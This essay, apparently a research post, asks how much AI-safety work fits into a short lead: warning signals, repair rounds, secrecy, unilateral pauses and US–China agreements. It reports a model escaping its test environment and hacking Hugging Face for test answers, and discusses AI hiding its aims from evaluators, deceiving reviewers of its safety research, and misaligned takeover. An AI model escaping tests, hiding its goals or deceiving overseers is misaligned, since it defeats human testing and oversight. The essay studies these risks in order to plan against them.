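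In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and the competitor accelerates if it thinks the chance that a laboratory is advanced is above 60%. If every laboratory with a finding published a warning, the competitor would always accelerate. But only 18% of the advanced laboratories publish one, compared with 28% of the others, so exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories. At that share the competitor is indifferent between accelerating and not, and it accelerates after 61% of warnings.

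In the model, therefore, the laboratories with the most to warn about often say nothing. Paying or praising them for warnings helps only up to a point. When Ding raises the reward enough, a third of advanced laboratories and half of the others publish, but the competitor accelerates every time, and the overall risk of an accident is higher than if nobody could publish. Without an outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk, because a laboratory that shares in the harm speaks up only if it gains more from the protection than it loses from the competitor's reaction.

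A confidential channel to the people who need to fix the problem works much better. In the example, adding one reduces the share of public warnings that cause acceleration from 61% to 8% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large, even though the confidential reports reach fewer defenders.

Ding chose these numbers for illustration, and the result depends on the competitor believing it can still catch up. If the competitor thinks it can't, the same warning would discourage it.

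Gan's equation gives a rough estimate of how much lead time the leader could lose to such a signal. Suppose the leader's methods stay perfectly secret, but a warning persuades the follower to put four times as much compute into its research. That doubles the speed of the follower's own research and cuts its catch-up time from 20 months to 13. The leader would lose nearly all of the eight months it had gained from secrecy.

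## What safety work fits into a short lead

A company that expects a six-month lead can finish some of its safety work before the lead begins. Other work has to wait until the new system exists, and some of that work takes about as long no matter how many people the company assigns to it. The usefulness of a short lead depends largely on how much work has to wait.

### What a developer can do beforehand

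A company can decide early who may stop the project and on what evidence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes such rules for a project run by the American government. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. A capability would trigger a report well before it was serious enough to trigger a halt, so the leaders would have time to think. Staff and leaders could each call an emergency pause. The project would move to its next stage only after presenting a "safety case", a reasoned argument that continuing is safe enough.

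Hastings-Woodhouse also wants an emergency channel for warnings, modelled on CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. A delay of a few hours hardly matters to a company with a lead of months, but if its managers spend two weeks arguing about whether a test result is bad enough to stop for, they use up about 15% of a three-month lead.

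Developers can also write their test procedures and monitoring software early, and train people to use them. A weaker model is enough to test whether a monitor misses obvious misbehaviour, or whether staff stop reading its alerts after many false alarms. The plan in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* includes a preparation phase for this kind of work. That phase has already begun and lasts until AI makes research labour at AI companies about three times as productive.

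Theoretical work can start at any time too, but nobody can plan when it will produce a discovery. Researchers on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog doubt that anyone will soon understand misalignment well enough to predict whether a particular attempt at alignment will succeed. They would instead rely on practical methods and repeated checks, and they accept that this means largely giving up on arguing from principle that a system is safe.

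### What has to wait for the system

Nobody can measure how a system behaves before it exists. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, discussed an example in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. One of OpenAI's models had used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test. Earlier models had shown the separate parts of this behaviour, so developers could have known what to watch for, but they needed the new model itself to find out that it would combine them.

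Repairs also take time. As an invented example, suppose one round takes ten weeks: two to find the cause of a problem, six to retrain the later stages of the model and two to test the result. A three-month lead has room for one round, a year for five and three years for 15. Extra staff can run more tests side by side, but they can't start the second round until they know the result of the first. If extra chips halved the retraining time, three months would still allow only one complete round.

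Some failures may not show up in tests. Kokotajlo expects alignment to be slow mainly because a capable system with bad aims may realise that its developers would consider them bad, and hide them until it no longer needs to. In that case, developers can learn little from a good test result unless they have some other way of knowing what the system is trying to do. Running the same tests on more computers would not give them one.

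### Three months, a year and three years

In three months, a company could run the tests it had prepared, restrict what the new system can access, warn people whose software the system can attack, and complete one round of fixes. It would not have time to replace its whole approach if it found that approach was wrong. OpenAI spent six months on safety work for GPT-4, a far weaker system. The company also could not use the full three months for a pause, because in the AI2040 roadmap people eventually hand the management of AI development over to AI systems, and those systems need some of the lead to proceed carefully.

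Kokotajlo thinks three months is nowhere near enough, even if expert-level AI does much of the research. He expects developers to have to stop and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, perhaps restarting some training runs with a different design. He also thinks a safe system may take longer to build, just as a car with seat belts and airbags costs more than one without.

A year would be enough to compare several training methods, look for the cause of a fault instead of only suppressing it, and let outside researchers raise objections. The Anthropic researchers think existing methods can adequately align early AGI, at least under ideal circumstances. If they are right, a year may be ample. Kokotajlo guesses that the work will take more than a year, and he isn't sure that ten would be enough. He would expect ten years to be too few if people had to do all the research themselves.

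With three years, a developer could abandon one design, build another and train specialists to work on it. It could even consider whole brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain on a computer, so that people could think at the speed of AI. The roadmap's estimate for this is three to five years, with very low confidence, and it assumes powerful AI systems and a budget that might run to trillions of dollars. But no company can count on three years, since even perfect secrecy gives the leader less than two in Gan's main scenario.

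### What a month of safety research is worth

Gan's model also has an equation for how safety research reduces the danger:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · F′] · e^(−S)

- λ is the chance per month of a catastrophic failure or loss of control.
- h(F) is the danger of having a system of capability F in use.
- k(F) · F′ is the extra danger of training stronger systems, which depends on F′, the speed at which capability rises. It is zero during a pause.
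- S is the stock of safety knowledge. At the leader's normal spending it grows by 0.086 a month.

Six months of research add 0.52 to S, which reduces the danger at every later level of capability by about 40%. Twelve months reduce it by about 64%.

A company that pauses can do better than this by moving compute from capability research to safety. At full speed, the leading company in Gan's model spends 50% of its compute on capability and 5% on safety. Moving the full 50% to safety gives safety research 11 times as much compute but makes it only about 2.2 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no compute of its own and that the other half grows with the square root of the compute spent on it.

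In Gan's scenario, an unpaced takeoff has a 75% risk of catastrophe. The equation gives these results for extra research done before the takeoff:

| Extra safety research | Danger multiplied by | 75% risk becomes | 75% risk becomes, with capability compute moved to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.77 | 66% | 55% |
| 6 months | 0.60 | 56% | 37% |
| 12 months | 0.36 | 39% | 14% |
| 36 months | 0.05 | 6% | 0.2% |

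The percentages leave out rivals and any danger during the extra months. They also rest on assumed values. Gan chose 0.086 so that a 12-month delay would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%, the reduction the AI Futures Project guessed government limits on risk would achieve. The 39% in the table is therefore essentially the same guess.

Gan also assumes that researchers learn as much in a month before the breakthrough as in a month after it. If that is right, a company that starts safety research a year early gains as much safety knowledge as one that wins a year's lead, without having to keep anything secret. But if researchers learned four times as much per month from the new system, three months with it would be worth a year of preparation. And if nothing learned from older systems applied to the new one, starting early would gain nothing. Gan's equation allows for such differences, but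 nobody has the data to say how large they are.

The smooth decline in the table may also be misleading. If alignment depends on one discovery that nobody has made, the danger could stay about the same through years of research and then drop suddenly.

### Preparing for a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that nearly all the safety work has to happen while the new kind of AI is still obscure and good only for toy demonstrations, or even earlier. That work includes developing alignment methods and procedures for testing in sealed environments. He thinks superintelligence might arrive while the developers are still exploring what they have built, leaving them no period of ordinary use to learn from.

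It is hard to prepare for a system that nobody can describe. Byrnes's solution is to study the brain, but much of his preparation will be wasted if the new AI does not resemble it. He also expects the new AI to keep learning after training, so it might fail a test of a dangerous skill one week and learn the skill the next. Test procedures designed for a model that stays the same between tests could then give false reassurance.

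The best reply is that the dangerous systems may be much like today's. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post from July 2026, suggests that AI at the level of top human experts may be similar enough to current models that the same imperfect alignment methods will mostly keep working. If Greenblatt is right that any new approach will appear first in a weak version, developers will also be able to practise on that version.

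Byrnes answers that language models get almost all their abilities from imitating human writing, and that the new kind of AI he describes would not. He expects it to be much more prone to scheming and deception. A safety method that works because a model imitates decent people might fail completely on this kind of AI. He is happy for others to work on the risks of language models, but he considers them the smaller problem.

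The Anthropic researchers and Byrnes may both be right about different systems. The researchers' claim covers early AGI built with roughly present methods, and nobody can test Byrnes's claim until someone builds the kind of system he fears. Some preparation is useful for both kinds of system. Rules about who can stop a project, secure places to run tests and staff who have practised an emergency halt don't depend on how the AI works inside. Monitoring tools and training methods depend on it much more, so they are the most likely to need redoing when there is little time left.

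### Letting AI do the safety research

AIs doing research might fit years of safety work into a few months. Kokotajlo imagines a billion of them thinking at 100 times human speed, so that each would do 25 years of thinking in three months. He finds it plausible that they could solve alignment in a few years, rather than in three months, but only if they were themselves aligned and not deceiving anyone.

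Faster thinking speeds up only some steps. In the earlier example of ten-week rounds, suppose AI researchers could instantly find the cause of each problem and test each repair. Retraining would still take six weeks, so a three-month lead would have room for two rounds instead of one.

Byrnes doubts that alignment research done by AI would be any good. He argues that an AI that isn't aligned has no interest in solving alignment, so it will try at best to impress the people checking its work and at worst to deceive them. People are often impressed by alignment ideas that turn out to be wrong. In his own scenario, by the time the new kind of AI could contribute to alignment research, inventing superintelligence would be much easier for it, because that would take only a little more tinkering, whereas alignment would need difficult conceptual work.

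The results of 2026 make it harder to doubt that AI can do research, but checking that research is still a problem. A computer could verify every step of the proof about fluid flow, and the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic was in well-specified tasks. No program can similarly verify that a system's aims are acceptable.

Gan's paper is a small example of how such work is done now. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, then personally checked all of the output. The AI did much of the labour, but a person still had to understand the result before anyone could rely on it. The AI2040 roadmap predicts the same limit at a much larger scale. Beyond a certain point, it argues, smarter AI wouldn't speed up safety research, because people would have to hold it back until they had understood its work.

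Suppose AI makes 80% of safety work ten times faster, and the other 20% is human judgement that takes as long as before. A year's work then takes 3.4 months, and even infinitely fast AI would reduce that only to 2.4 months. If human judgement is half of the work, a year's work takes 6.6 months. These proportions are invented, but they show that a company gains more by making its results easier to check than by making its AI even faster.

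A company can do some of that in advance, while its AI is still weak enough for reviewers to catch its mistakes. For instance, it can train the reviewers and decide what evidence would convince them.

### What secrecy costs safety research

Secrecy gives a leader time for safety work but reduces the number of people who can do it. Byrnes sees no good solution to this. If others learn how the new AI works, they will build it too, and there will be no time for anything. If it stays secret, there can be no public assessment of the risks and no widespread alignment research on the new system.

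*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, argues that a secret project would probably leave a few dozen people to make the latest systems trustworthy and judge whether they had succeeded. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. The essay compares this to the Manhattan Project, where a few physicists had to work out whether the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Those physicists could calculate the answer from known physics, but nobody has comparable laws for predicting what aims an AI will pick up in training.

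The essayist used to think openness was dangerous because it would start a race that someone careless would win. He changed his mind mainly because he came to believe that rivals were already racing about as fast as they could, whatever the leader announced. He also expected the Chinese government to learn the leader's secrets through spying, as Stalin had learned more about the Manhattan Project than Congress knew. In that case, secrecy would mainly keep the ideas from people who could help.

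He now favours a compromise. Companies would keep their model weights secure but publish how capable their best internal systems are and their reasons for thinking those systems are safe. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get closely monitored access to the models the company uses internally. He guesses that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. If 30 people were working on it inside the company, that would equal 300 to 30,000 people. Outsiders would achieve less per person because they would have less information, but even the low end of the range would be a large gain.

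His argument is more convincing about China than about another American company. A competitor without a spy at the leading company would learn something new from published scores. If it then put more chips into research, the leader could lose much of the time it had gained through secrecy.

Even moderate secrecy can slow outside safety work considerably. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR staff member describes preparing a report on the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to explain in advance how each question related to misalignment, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

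The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies decided what to remove. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss everything it had learned. In one exercise, the group was a single employee, who hid how the exercise was going from his manager for three weeks. When METR could talk to more people, they quickly raised considerations that the small group had missed. With a three-month lead, their comments would have come too late to use.

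A leader could try to avoid this problem by sharing its safety results and keeping its capability ideas secret. Some results are easy to separate from those ideas. For example, reporting how a company responds to alarms, or how often reviewers miss a planted fault, wouldn't help anyone train a better model. The AI Futures Project makes the same point about safety arguments in general.

Other safety results reveal the model's design. METR asked the four companies whether any of their models could reason internally in something other than readable language, because that would make the reasoning much harder to monitor. All four said no. A yes would have been important for safety, but competitors would also have learned that an unusual design was worth trying. Likewise, researchers who report that a certain training step makes models deceptive have to name the step. The more unusual the breakthrough,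 the more often this will happen, because researchers can't explain what is wrong with an unfamiliar system without explaining how it works.

A company also can't always tell in advance which technical details matter for safety. The METR employee argues that complete openness would let outsiders look around and notice problems nobody had thought to ask about, but concedes that it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the American lead over China. Assessors who work inside the company are a compromise because they can see the design without publishing it, though there will never be thousands of them.

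### Would a leader burn its lead?

None of this preparation helps if the leader keeps racing. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". One advocate of the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy had always allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments, though he admitted that Anthropic had let people think it was binding.

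According to Lawfare, Anthropic has also argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion needed. This is a good argument against an indefinite pause, but a weaker one against a pause that uses only part of the company's lead and ends before anyone overtakes it. To plan such a pause, the company would need a good estimate of how long its rivals would take to catch up, which nobody has, and its managers would face pressure to assume that the time was short.

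The AI2040 roadmap recommends pausing late, when AI systems are just capable enough to take over safety research, because that is when a month's pause produces the most safety work. It makes an exception for a leader with poor security whose main rival relies on its leaks. Such a leader loses very little by slowing down early, because the rival slows down too. Kokotajlo makes a similar point about the United States and China.

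The roadmap also considers a company that stops and lets itself be overtaken, to put everything into safety research and offer the results to whoever takes the lead. It says this might look like the obviously right choice in hindsight, but expects chief executives to resist it strongly. In practice, it expects companies to push capabilities too far before slowing down, if they slow down at all.

Charbel Raphael quotes rough odds for Greenblatt's scenarios. A leading company spends its lead on safety in 25% of cases. In another 45%, only a small internal team makes a serious effort, and in 15% there is even less willingness to act. The estimated risk from misaligned AI is 20% in the first case, 45% in the second and 75% in the last. The later roadmap rates the careful company's chances lower, and says that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of its plan. All these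 figures are personal judgements, but on these odds a leading company probably wouldn't spend its lead on safety.

A promise to slow down might persuade others to do the same. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which companies race although each would prefer a slower race, and some keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the model, if one company can convincingly commit to more safety work, its competitors slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. But competitors must be able to see that the company is keeping its promise, which is difficult if it hides its research.

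### Time from an agreement

Many people at the companies would rather slow down together. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees asked the US government for help with a plan to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they wanted an international framework, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the "need" to slow down.

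The most detailed proposal that month was the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In its scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres and publish their AI research. In the mid-2030s they pause AI development at the level of top human experts and use that AI to work on alignment, before superintelligence arrives in 2040. Companies would still guard their model weights, but they would have few research secrets left to protect, so outside researchers could work on the newest systems without reducing anyone's lead.

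According to Astral Codex Ten, the planners think inspectors could account for about 98.5% of AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. The pause still couldn't last indefinitely, because treaties break down and better chips and algorithms would eventually make dangerous AI possible on ordinary research hardware. The planners give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%.

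Gan compares an agreed pause with a pause by the leader alone. If both countries race, the risk of catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause reduces it to 29% if only the leader pauses and to 27% if both do. An agreement therefore adds little in the first year, but it lets both sides keep pausing past the point where a leader acting alone would lose its lead. A two-year agreed pause reduces the risk to 7%, and a three-year one to 2.3%.

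The 7% also depends on the assumption that the first country to finish somehow makes the other's programme safe. If the second country instead continues with its own poorer safety practices, the risk after a two-year pause is 79%, about the same as in a race. Sharing safety research may therefore matter as much as the length of the pause.

Cheating also gets easier with time. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that secretly restarts would need 12 months to catch up at the beginning but only 5.7 months after two years. Each side then has less time to notice and respond, so it has to spend more on monitoring. With Gan's illustrative costs, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. Requiring both to do the same safety research makes the agreement worth more to each and extends this to 25 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends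 it to nearly 32 months.

Plan A's pause lasts about five years, and the stock of chips would keep growing during it. Its planners want to make that growth reversible. Each country would hold a switch that could disable the other's new data centres, or the two would build them in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without starting a war. If the agreement collapsed, both countries would be back to roughly the number of chips they started with.

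*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter agreement, also led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous research as well as large training runs. Restricting research would matter most if the next breakthrough needed few chips. But Byrnes thinks it is hopeless to regulate people who experiment with toy models and publish the results. If he is right that the new AI needs little hardware, counting chips won't stop it either, and an agreement will fail in the same circumstances that make a secret lead shortest.
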